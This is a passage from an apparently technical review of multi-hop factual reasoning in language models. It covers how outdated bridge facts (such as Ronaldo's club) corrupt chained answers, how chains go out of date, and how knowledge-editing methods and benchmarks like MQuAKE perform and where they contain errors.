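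If real dated facts behave similarly, the difficulty depends on which link has changed. Suppose a player moves to a club that has had the same coach for ten years. The transfer is new, but the model has seen the coach's name in many contexts, so it should be able to combine the two facts. If the player stays and the club appoints a new coach a month before the training data ends, the new fact is the second hop, and the model may be able to state it but not use it. The Ronaldo question is of this second kind, because he stayed at Al-Nassr while the coaches changed. His fame may make the question easier, because almost any article about a new Al-Nassr coach mentions him, and models did combine facts that appeared in the same document. A player at a second-division club would not have this advantage. This prediction is based on results with invented facts. Testing it would require chains in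 which the changed link is known, with a separate question for each hop.

### Countries and years as bridges

Tests that use real facts need to guard against shortcuts. A model that has read many match reports from 2023 may connect Ronaldo directly with Luís Castro and give the right name without first identifying his club. Balesni and colleagues warn that such memorised pairs can make a model seem to reason when it doesn't.

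On questions chosen to exclude such shortcuts, the best models of 2024 correctly combined two facts they knew more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. These rates correspond to compositionality gaps of less than 20% and about 95%.

A question with a country as its bridge might ask for the capital of the country where Ronaldo was born, while one with a year might ask who was Britain's prime minister in the year he was born. A model that knows the facts can state that he was born in 1985 and that Margaret Thatcher was prime minister in 1985, but it rarely combines them without writing out the steps. This is probably because texts often refer to a country indirectly, such as through a person's nationality or a company's home market, and then add a fact about it, but few go from a person's birth to what else happened that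 year. The 5% is also far below the 50% that Balesni and colleagues would expect if the order of the layers were the only obstacle.

This makes some temporal questions harder than others with the same number of hops. In PAT-Questions, the bridge is usually a club, an employer or a head of state. In TDBench's harder Olympic questions, a model has to work out the year from the number of the Games, and in some Complex-TR questions, one event supplies the dates for another. Models probably fail most often at the step where they must work out a date and then use it without writing it down.

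### Newer models do better without writing

By January 2026, the strongest models could combine unrelated facts without writing out intermediate steps much more often than earlier ones. On questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge can't explain the failures, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly but did worse on the chains than the older Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

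The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler has no useful content, but it gives the network extra positions at which to compute before it must answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so the test started the model's answer for it and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. The model may still have sometimes reasoned out of sight, which would make its scores too high, but this is unlikely.

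The questions cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly atomic numbers, ages at death, prizes and US states. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two hops, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so the scores depend on both the choice of facts and the model. None of these facts changes over time, so the results measure how well a model chains old knowledge, not how well it handles recent events. Many of the questions require the model to work out a year, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Models seem to have less difficulty with years than they did in 2024, although the question types are too different for a direct comparison.

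OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning in any run.

Four of the prompts form a ladder. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named. The prompts differ only in how they identify the capital:

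| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each rung adds another fact to find, and Astra's accuracy falls each time, though by uneven amounts. Replacing "the Danube" with "the longest river through Ulm" lowered accuracy by only 8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 50 runs, while replacing "Ulm" with "Einstein's birth city" lowered it by 42. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

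This is a small test. Running one question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but it doesn't replace testing 50 different questions. Subramani also chose the published examples because they were instructive. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and Subramani had just made up many of them, so those are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

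*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), where "no-CoT" means without chain of thought, tests whether models can join facts without having to remember them, by supplying every link in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these questions right and Astra got all of them, with up to ten hops. Astra can evidently follow a long chain when the prompt contains the facts. It can't follow as many hops when it has to remember them, which suggests that retrieving each fact at the right moment is now the harder part.

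Astra's design may help explain this. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that OpenAI used looped layers for part of the model, and that its researchers say they limited how far the looping goes. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment compared looped and ordinary versions of the same small model, while Astra and Sol differ in many other ways. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to the looping. Without an unlooped version of Astra for comparison, the cause of the improvement remains uncertain.

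### What writing the steps down repairs

Chain of thought avoids the problem of the second lookup without changing the network. Once a model has written "Ronaldo plays for Al-Nassr", it reads the club's name as input when producing the next word. The name enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer is available for the second lookup, and "Who coaches Al-Nassr?" is the kind of single-fact question the model has learned to answer. The model no longer has to find the bridge entity early enough to leave layers for the second lookup, and the upper layers no longer have to handle the entity in an unfamiliar form.

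A model can work through a chained question by writing out intermediate steps, for as many steps as it has room to write. A looped network does something similar internally by passing its hidden state through the same layers again.

Writing out the steps helps most when models can't combine the facts at all without it. Balesni and colleagues' models went from guessing to good accuracy on questions about the same invented couples when they could write the steps. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of the questions about atomic numbers and prizes. These included the four-hop questions, on which every model scored at or near chance without written reasoning.

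The same difference shows up beyond factual questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before models that may not write any reasoning fail half the time. The limit was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the limit for frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. On software tasks with written reasoning, the comparable limit doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains in ability since GPT-4 came from written reasoning, not from more reasoning within a single pass.

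The benefit was smaller for questions about the present. In PAT-Questions, multi-hop scores rose from 9.3% to 16.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 5.3% to 11.2% for Llama-2-7B. These scores give a rough estimate of the compositionality gap if we assume that writing repaired every failure to combine known facts and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 would then have known both facts in 16.0% of the chains but answered only 9.3% of all chains correctly when it answered directly, a gap of 42%. The same calculation gives 53% for Llama-2-7B. Both are close to the two-hop gaps on MQuAKE, 41% for Llama 3 and 56% for GPT-J.

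The agreement may be partly luck. A prompt that asks for reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse, and GPT-3.5 refused often. Some of its direct answers may have been lucky guesses. Spelling out the steps also doesn't help every model, since GPT-3.5 did worse on TDBench's Olympic questions when it did so.

Even if all of the gain came from combining facts better, GPT-3.5 still missed 84% of the chained questions after writing out its reasoning. The gain came mainly from questions whose answers had not changed in the past year. Written reasoning could not have helped the model name Al-Nassr from memory, because Ronaldo joined the club after the model's knowledge cutoff.

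## How one outdated fact misdirects a chain

When asked who coaches Ronaldo's team, a model whose information still lists him at Manchester United will look up Manchester United's coach. Even if it finds the right coach for that club, its answer will be wrong, so skill at combining facts doesn't prevent the error. Which wrong answer it gives depends on which fact is outdated and, if both are, on whether they date from the same time.

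### Which link is outdated

For the December 2023 question, whose gold answer is Luís Castro, the possibilities include these:

| Outdated | Club | Coach | When the pair was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | Manchester United | Erik ten Hag | Until November 2022 |
| Second hop only | Al-Nassr | Rudi Garcia | Until April 2023 |
| Both, same period | Manchester United | Ole Gunnar Solskjær | Autumn 2021 |
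| Both, different periods | Manchester United | Louis van Gaal | Never |

Ten Hag did coach Manchester United in December 2023, so the answer "Ten Hag" is a true fact about the wrong club. The answer "Garcia" has the right club but an old coach, much like an error in a single lookup. Van Gaal coached Manchester United from 2014 to 2016, when Ronaldo was at Real Madrid, so the answer "Van Gaal" combines two facts that were each once true, but never at the same time.

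Meem and colleagues asked five models which team Ronaldo plays for and who coaches it. Mistral-7B and Google's Flan-T5-XL answered Real Madrid and José Mourinho. Mourinho coached Real Madrid from 2010 to 2013, and Ronaldo played there throughout, so the two answers are outdated but consistent with each other. GPT-3.5 answered Manchester United and Solskjær, a pair that is also outdated and consistent but much more recent. Mistral-7B came out in September 2023, five years after Ronaldo left Madrid and ten years after Mourinho did, so a training cutoff can't explain why its answer was that old.

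These two models also don't seem to have worked through the links one at a time, using the latest available fact for each. Real Madrid changed coach several times after Mourinho, so a model that looked up the club's most recent coach would have named someone else. The models more likely relied on a direct association between Ronaldo and Mourinho, who are often mentioned together in football writing. But one question about one very famous player isn't enough to confirm this.

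The final answer often has more than one possible explanation. In December 2023, the coaches of Real Madrid, Juventus and Manchester United were Carlo Ancelotti, Massimiliano Allegri and Erik ten Hag, and each had coached Ronaldo at that club. A model that answered "Ancelotti" might have combined an outdated club with its current coach, or recalled the seasons from 2013 to 2015, when Ancelotti coached Ronaldo in Madrid. To tell these apart, a tester has to ask the model which club and date it used.

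Automatic marking has the same difficulty. A program that identifies outdated answers by comparing them with a list of Al-Nassr's former coaches would recognise Garcia but classify Solskjær as made up. To recognise Solskjær, it needs the former coaches of every club Ronaldo has played for. Without the coaches' dates, it would also wrongly accept Van Gaal as a formerly correct answer.

A model can give mixed answers because the facts it has memorized come from different dates. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) tested 24 models on 130 changing facts, such as heads of government, athletes' clubs and chief executives, and compared their answers with Wikidata's dated entries as of 18 December 2023. Each question was asked in three wordings, and a model got credit if any of them produced the current answer. Even so, 42% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 13% of GPT-4's were outdated.

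They then dated each correct or outdated answer by the period in which it was true. OpenELM 1.1B, a small Apple model from 2024, gave answers dating from 2006 to 2020, with most between 2012 and 2016. OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave answers dating from 2006 to 2022. Many models also changed their answer when the wording changed slightly. A model whose answers span more than a decade would probably sometimes answer two hops of one chain with facts from different years, though this is an inference because the tests covered only single lookups.

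### How quickly a chain goes out of date

A calculation shows how much faster a chain goes out of date than its individual links. Suppose a footballer changes team every three years on average and a club changes its coach every two, so the yearly rates are a = 1/3 and b = 1/2.

If the rate is constant, the chance of a team change in a short stretch of time is a times the length of that stretch. Divide t years into n equal stretches, and the chance that the player stays put in all of them is (1 − at/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−at). The same reasoning gives e^(−bt) for the coach. If the two kinds of change are independent, the chances multiply:

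P(neither link has changed) = e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a + b)t)

With the rates above, this gives:

| Years since both facts were current | Same team | Same coach | Neither has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 61% | 43% |
| 2 | 51% | 37% | 19% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% | 8% |

Half of the chains are outdated after about ten months, although it takes 17 months for half of the coaches to change and 25 months for half of the teams.

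The same rates also give the mix of errors for a model whose facts all date from the same day. After a year, only the coach would be outdated in 28% of its chains, only the team in 17%, and both in 11%. When the team has changed, these figures count the old club's coach, because that is the coach the model will look up.

If the second relation never changes, b is zero and the formula reduces to e^(−at). A question about the year a player's club was founded therefore goes out of date at the same rate as a question about the club itself, with 72% of answers unchanged after a year. Each additional link that can change adds its own rate to the exponent.

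The calculation assumes, among other things, that a change always alters the answer. This is false for a question about the club's country if the player moves to another club in the same country. It also assumes that time is counted from the day when both facts were current. For Mistral-7B's answer about Ronaldo, that day was years before the training data ended.

Constant rates describe offices with fixed terms poorly. If teams changed exactly every three years and coaches exactly every two, and we started measuring at a random point in each cycle, 67% of teams and 50% of coaches would be the same after a year. Both would be the same in 33% of chains.

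Changes may also coincide, as when a new owner dismisses the coach and sells half the squad. With survival rates of 72% and 61% for the single links, the rate for the chain could be anywhere from 32%, if the two changes coincided as rarely as possible, to 61%, if every team change came with a change of coach. Chains also change at different rates. Suppose half of them change once every six years and the other half once every eight months. The average rate is still 5/6 a year, but 53% of the chains survive the first year instead of 43%, and the survivors are mostly the slow ones.

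Scores on PAT-Questions fell far less than the table would suggest. At the table's rates, four chains in five would have changed between December 2021 and December 2023, but GPT-3.5 did almost as well on the benchmark's chains when marked against the 2023 answers as against the 2021 answers. Many second relations in the benchmark are permanent, and the few chains GPT-3.5 could answer were probably about facts that change slowly.

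### Whether the new fact is missing or just not recalled

The calculation treats the old fact as the only one the model has, which is correct if the fact changed after the knowledge cutoff. If it changed earlier, the training text contains both facts, and an outdated answer may mean that the model has the new fact but doesn't produce it.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, built a benchmark called evolveQA to examine this. Its questions come from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. The researchers used a language model to find details that changed from one document to the next, such as the number of Amazon's data-centre regions supporting its search service Kendra, which rose from four to five to seven. For each of the 12 models tested, they ignored documents later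 than that model's cutoff, so the gold answer was always something the model could have learned. This left 717 to 922 questions per model.

When the models answered freely, they were right on 12% to 51% of the questions, depending on the model and the subject, and gave an outdated answer on 23% to 55%. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, they were right on 53% to 76%. Nakshatri and colleagues found that when a model's free answer was outdated, the models on average still chose the right option in 32% of cases for disease outbreaks, 41% for Microsoft's services and 45% for Amazon's. Questions with an outdated free answer but a right multiple-choice answer made up roughly 12% to 22% of all questions.

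These figures overstate how often the models had the new fact in memory, because some of the right choices were guesses. A model guessing blindly among four options would be right a quarter of the time. If every model either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the models would have known the new fact in about 10% to 27% of the outdated cases. The options can also hint at the answer. Cloud services tend to expand, so a model that always picked the largest number might do well without having learned the latest announcement.

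Accuracy was lower when the wrong options included a former answer. On these multiple-choice questions about Amazon's services, GPT-4.1-mini scored 48%, compared with 63% on all of the Amazon questions. The models evidently hold some newer facts that they fail to produce unprompted, but in many of the cases where they gave outdated answers, the new fact may be absent.

A June 2026 study, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. Hossain, Saha and colleagues used Wikidata to collect 8,746 direct successions between 2010 and 2024 among heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

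The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new names, rather than having it write an answer. They did this after "Who is the head coach of…?" and again after a dated version, "As of…, who was the head coach of…?" They counted a record as a conflict only if the old name was more probable without the date and the new name was more probable with it. They also left out records where the new name was still very improbable with the date, since the model had probably never learned it. Between 28% and 66% of the records passed this filter.

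Without a date, all four models preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of the records. That is close to chance, and the models may be guessing when the office-holders are obscure. Of the records that passed the filter, 4% to 10% were conflicts, with the lowest share in the smallest model and the highest in Llama. The share reached 24% for heads of state, perhaps because so much has been written about both the old and new leaders.

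For those conflicts, Hossain and colleagues pushed the models towards the new name in 61% to 81% of cases by putting "In" and a date before the plain question. This result is partly built into the definition, because a record counts as a conflict only if a similar date cue has already worked. A more informative comparison is with a prompt telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, which worked in only 15% to 42% of cases. If the same holds for other questions, the word "currently" is a weaker cue than a date.

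The researchers also copied the hidden state at one upper layer from the dated question into the undated one, which switched the model's preferred name in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. So the new name was available in the weights, and the wording of the question determined which name the model preferred.

The study has a narrow scope. When the models wrote freely, they often produced something other than a name, and no intervention reliably got them to give the new name. The study also tested only four models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the much larger models that people use in late 2026.

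Both studies tested only single facts, so applying their results to chains is an inference. In evolveQA, the models did better when the right answer was listed among the options. A chained question never names the bridge entity, even when it lists possible final answers. For example, a list of Castro, Solskjær and Ten Hag doesn't include Al-Nassr. The first hop therefore resembles an open-ended question, the format in which models most often gave outdated answers.

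### What a date in the prompt changes

Only PAT-Questions offers a comparison that includes chains. Meem and colleagues also ran the open models without telling them to assume it was December 2021. Marked against the answers for that month, the exact-match scores in per cent were:

| Model | Single-hop, no date | Single-hop, with date | Multi-hop, no date | Multi-hop, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
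| Falcon-7B | 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.6 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The date raised scores by 0 to 3.1 points on single questions and by at most one point on chains, or about 33 of the 3,290 chained questions. It never lowered a score, but nearly all of the errors remained.

Nakshatri and colleagues found similar results with single facts. Adding a current date to the prompt changed accuracy by between −4.5 and +4.7 points, with no consistent benefit. Specifying the service and detail the question was about helped more, raising accuracy by up to 11 points.

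The date cue's success rate of 61% to 81% applies only to records that Hossain and colleagues had already identified as conflicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most conflicts, the date prefix corrected about 480 of them, or 5.5% of all 8,746 records. In the smallest Qwen model, it corrected about 62, or 0.7%. These gains are roughly similar in size to those in PAT-Questions, and they don't subtract any answers that the date made worse. A date can help a model recall a newer fact that it has learned, but in most cases it hasn't learned one.

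In a chain, a date also has to lead the model to the right fact at every link where old and new facts compete. If it did so 80% of the time at each link independently, it would fix 64% of the chains with two such links. That may be one reason the largest gain on chains was smaller than the largest gain on single questions, though it is hard to be sure when the differences are a point or less.

Questions about the present can also lead a model to give no answer, as GPT-3.5 often did in Meem and colleagues' test. On single-hop questions, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and especially GPT-3.5 tended to answer with facts that were true before their training cutoff, while Flan-T5-XL and Falcon-7B were more likely to invent an answer.

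A version of GPT-4 that could search the web still refused most of the chained questions. Of the 50 it was asked, it answered six correctly and six incorrectly, and said the information was unavailable for the other 38. Microsoft's New Bing, which also searched, got nine right and failed on 41. These systems date from early 2024 and the sample is small, but a refusal rate of 76% is too high to attribute to chance.

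### Why an outdated bridge is hard to notice

A refusal shows the user that something is missing, but an outdated bridge is hard to notice because the final answer doesn't mention it. Most people who follow football would spot the mistake in "Ronaldo plays for Manchester United", but far fewer would see anything wrong with the answer "Erik ten Hag", because he is a real coach who has managed a club where Ronaldo played.

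Checking the answer may not help either. Someone who looked up Ten Hag in December 2023 would have found that he did coach Manchester United, and a fact-checking program that tested only the last link would have accepted the answer. An outdated second hop is easier to catch, since a search for Rudi Garcia would have shown that he no longer coached Al-Nassr. A check of the final fact is therefore most likely to miss the most damaging error, a change of entity at the start of the chain.

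The same thing can happen when nobody intends to ask a chained question. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how to date a model's training data, describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B had to judge a workplace blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre. The model had to recall the limit, which is the bridge here, and then compare the reading with it. It used an outdated limit without expressing doubt. A worker who wants to know whether a reading is safe has little reason to ask which year's limit the model applied.

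A reply can sound confident and include a current date but still be outdated. In July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reported on 15 AI systems that had answered simple questions about facts that change. The question about the current version of Android was the hardest, with 10 systems giving outdated answers in German and 8 in English. Alibaba's Qwen stated in German that the iPhone 16 was Apple's current series "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out, although its English answer on the same day mentioned the iPhone 17.

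Those were also single lookups, but in a chain, an outdated answer would carry into the next step. If asked which chip the current iPhone uses, a system that still treats the iPhone 16 as the current model would answer the A18. That is the right chip for the iPhone 16, and the reply might not mention the phone, so a reader could miss the error.

Software has no reliable way to detect these cases from a model's hidden states. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on those states to find questions where an old fact was overriding a newer one. Given one such question and one ordinary one, it ranked them correctly 47% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they used the detector to choose which answers to correct, it missed so many conflicts that the correction worked on only 3% to 8% of them, compared with 32% to 54% when they specified where the conflicts were. The detector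 was looking for single outdated facts, but in a chain it would have to find the conflict in a bridge entity that the model may never write down.

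## What happens to chained answers when a fact is edited

Researchers can pick one fact in a chain, change it and check whether the final answer changes to match, although software can't reliably find outdated facts by itself. Suppose a model from 2022 places Ronaldo at Manchester United and gives England as the country where his club is based. If someone changes only the fact about his club, to Al-Nassr, the model should then answer "Saudi Arabia", provided it already stores Al-Nassr's location.

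Knowledge editing is a more direct test than questions about recent events because the tester knows exactly which fact changed and can ask the same chained question before and after the edit. If the new fact is invented, the model can't have memorised the chained answer from its training text. However, a failure may come from the editing method rather than the model, so it helps to compare several methods.

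### Two places to put a new fact

ROME, a method from 2022, changes the weights in one layer. It treats part of that layer as a memory. A matrix W receives a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as Ronaldo, and returns another list, which carries facts about him. ROME works out which list v would make the model answer "Al-Nassr" and then adds a correction to the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)cᵀ

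ROME sets the list c so that cᵀk = 1, so for Ronaldo the new matrix returns W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For other subjects, the product with c should be close to zero, which leaves their facts almost unchanged. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. A third method, MEND, trains a separate network to produce the weight changes.

MeLLo stores edited facts as sentences in an external memory, without changing the model's weights. The model splits the question into single hops, the first being "Which club does Ronaldo play for?", and generates a tentative answer, Manchester United. A search program then fetches the stored sentence closest in meaning to that question, "Ronaldo plays for Al-Nassr". The model checks whether the sentence contradicts its answer and, if so, replaces the answer with the one in the sentence. It then generates the next question, "In which country does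 Al-Nassr play?", and repeats these steps until the chain ends.

### Edited facts that don't reach the chain

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced both MeLLo and the MQuAKE benchmark. To build each of the benchmark's chains, a program follows two to four links through a small part of Wikidata, limited to 37 common relations and the most common fifth of entities. GPT-3.5 writes three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

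The larger part of the benchmark has 9,218 chains with one to four invented changes each, such as Nintendo producing the Ford Mustang. The other part has 1,868 chains, all but two of which have two or three hops, and each chain has one real change. For example, when Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changed too.

Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions in the invented part. After MEMIT changed the relevant facts, the model recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked directly but answered only 7.0% of the chains. With ROME, it answered 7.4%. Failed edits can't explain the drop, because even if every chain had needed four successful edits, multiplying the rates would predict about 35% (0.962⁴ × 40.5%).

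ROME's formula suggests one reason. The changed matrix returns the new fact only when it receives k, the list that the subject's name produces in that layer. If the edited fact is Al-Nassr's coach and the question mentions only Ronaldo, the model may not identify the club until after that layer. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) supports this account, finding that models tend to retrieve facts about an unnamed subject from deeper layers, whereas editing methods mostly change shallow ones.

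IFMET, an editor proposed in the same work, changes both shallow and deep layers. *CaKE* (2025) also designs its edits around the parts of the network that handle chained questions. But layer depth best explains why a chain fails when the edited fact comes second. If the edited fact comes first, as with Ronaldo's club, his name is in the question, and the edited layer receives it in the usual way.

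### Consequences on either side of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested edits to both the first and the second hop. They use "ripple effect" to mean the other facts that must change after an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits and six kinds of test, two of which use two-hop questions. In one, the tester edits the first hop, for example by changing Ronaldo's club and asking which country his club is in. In the other, the tester edits the second hop, for example by changing Al-Nassr's coach and asking who coaches Ronaldo's team.

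The remaining tests cover aliases, logical consequences (if A becomes B's sibling, B is also A's sibling) and facts that should stay the same. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

They compared weight editing with a much simpler method, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, list these two-hop scores for a Llama model with seven billion parameters, in per cent:

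| Type of edit | ROME, first hop edited | ROME, second hop edited | Fact in prompt, first hop edited | Fact in prompt, second hop edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about popular subjects | 37.4 | 16.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| Real, recent facts | 47.8 | 50.0 | 74.8 | 85.0 |
| False facts about random subjects | 35.5 | 49.5 | 73.8 | 80.3 |

Experiments with invented worlds suggested that a new fact would be harder to use as the second hop. In Cohen and colleagues' results, that is true only for popular subjects. For GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, ROME's averages for the two positions were almost identical, at 37.9% and 37.7%. The prediction may still hold for facts that a model learns from ordinary text, since ROME inserts facts differently. Cohen and colleagues also kept only questions that the model could already answer, so these chains were probably easier.

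The position of the edit mattered less than the editing method. When the new fact was in the prompt, the Llama model usually worked out its consequences, so its low scores after ROME edits don't show that it couldn't chain the facts.

Edited models often failed without reverting to the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the Llama model's failures after ROME edits. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest. Counting only outdated answers would therefore miss most of these failures.

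*ChainEdit* (2025) tries to include a fact's consequences in the edit by using logical rules to work out which related facts also have to change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J on 240 MQuAKE chains with an edited first hop and 359 with an edited second hop, asking about the edited fact, the unedited fact and the whole chain. This separates three possible failures: the edit didn't hold, it damaged the other fact, or the model couldn't combine the two.

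### Errors in the benchmark

Much of this research relies on MQuAKE, and Zhong and colleagues found that many of its gold answers contradict one another. In one chain, an edit changes the actor Kamal Haasan's citizenship from Indian to American. In another, the question is which continent his country of citizenship is on, and the gold answer is still "Asia". A model that applies the edit consistently will answer "North America" and be marked wrong.

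How often these conflicts occur depends on how many edits are active at once. The researchers mostly examined a widely used selection of 3,000 chains from the invented part. With the edits for 100 chains active, conflicts affect 67% of all chains in this selection and 76% of those in the real-change part. The affected chains are meant to stay unedited, and the original MQuAKE tests don't score them, but the conflicts matter to anyone who also wants to check that an edit has left other answers intact.

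Edited chains can also conflict with each other. When all 3,000 are edited at once, conflicts affect 998 of them, so a method that followed every edit perfectly would score at most about 67%. Editing one chain at a time avoids these conflicts.

Incomplete questions are a problem at every scale. In 672 of the 3,000 chains, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain is supposed to ask for the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler's employer, but the questions ask only for Mohler's religion, so changing the employer doesn't affect the answer to the question as written.

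Because of these errors, the better memory methods score much lower than they should. Zhong and colleagues built one called GWalk, which stores edits as triples and looks up the subject and then the relation, instead of comparing whole sentences. With all 3,000 chains edited, its score with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.6% on the original data to 71.5% on the corrected version. Almost all of the gain came from removing conflicts between edited chains.

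With 100 chains edited, removing those conflicts raised accuracy on the edited chains from 38% to 70%. The researchers counted only 14 chains with such a conflict, so correcting the gold answers for those chains could add at most 14 points. The rest of the increase must have another cause, perhaps a change in which edits the program could retrieve.

The correction to *MQuAKE* hardly changes the conclusion about weight editing. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-J's accuracy at 43.4% before ROME edits and 7.6% after them, compared with 40.5% and 7.4% in the corrected version. Zhong and colleagues also tested weight editing on 6,334 chains without conflicts. ROME scored below 1% with all three models, and MEND scored between about 7% and 13%. The test was harsh for ROME, which changes one fact at a time, because it had to apply the edits for at least 100 chains. The score also included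 unedited questions, so the edits had evidently damaged those answers too.

### When the memory returns the wrong fact

MeLLo's errors often begin with the search. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the question is about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and the edited fact names Parag Agrawal. The model's tentative answer was Elon Musk. MeLLo's search returned a stored sentence that was similar to the question but was about the chief executive of CBS. The model kept Musk as the bridge entity, so the next hop was about the wrong person. GWalk searched for Twitter first and found Agrawal.

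Retrieving an irrelevant edit can also cause errors. When asked where the Indian film *Premam* originated, the model correctly answered India. MeLLo then retrieved the invented fact that Carnatic music comes from Poland, and the model looked for Poland's capital instead of India's.

*Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Guo, Sun and colleagues, also finds that in other methods that work through a chain in order, an early mistake misdirects every later step. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, addresses this by having several model-driven agents criticise and revise the reasoning. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tests the problem by adding up to two irrelevant facts for each fact the question needs. It uses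 the 3,000-chain selection from MQuAKE, so faulty questions may also affect its scores.

A correct final answer can also hide a wrong step. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right. With GPT-3.5 and one real change at a time, MeLLo answered 88.1% of MQuAKE's questions correctly but got every hop right for only 52.8% of them (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, 2024).

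MeLLo's scores also vary between research groups. *MQuAKE* reports 51.3% with Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama, and all the real changes stored in memory. Cheng and colleagues report 51.6% for the same setup, but Zhong and colleagues measured 30.8% on the same uncorrected data. The groups may have used different versions of Vicuna. With differences this large, a gain of a few points over a published MeLLo score is weak evidence that a new method is better.

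### Edits that keep their dates

All these methods replace the old fact with the new one, which suits correcting a mistake better than recording a change. Ronaldo played for Manchester United in early 2022, and that is still true after his move to Al-Nassr. An edited model should answer Al-Nassr when asked about 2024 and Manchester United when asked about early 2022.

Weight editing is bad at preserving earlier facts when it adds new ones. On AToKE, a benchmark of single-hop questions with dates, GPT-J answered almost 100% of questions about the current period correctly after ROME edits, but only 2.4% of those about the earlier period. An extension called METO, which includes dates in the edit, raised accuracy on the earlier period to 20.3%.

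Cheng and colleagues' method, TEMPLE-MQA, keeps both facts in an external memory that they call a time-aware graph. For Ronaldo, the graph might contain:

(Ronaldo, member of sports team, Manchester United) [start time: 2021, end time: 2022]

(Ronaldo, member of sports team, Al-Nassr) [start time: 2023]

A language model first turns the question into a path of hops, such as from Ronaldo to a club and from the club to the person who coaches it, and extracts the period the question asks about. For each hop, a program finds the stored facts about the current subject, including those under its aliases, and removes any from the wrong period. It then picks the remaining fact whose relation and type of object are closest in meaning to the hop. If no fact is close enough, the language model answers that hop from the knowledge stored in its parameters.

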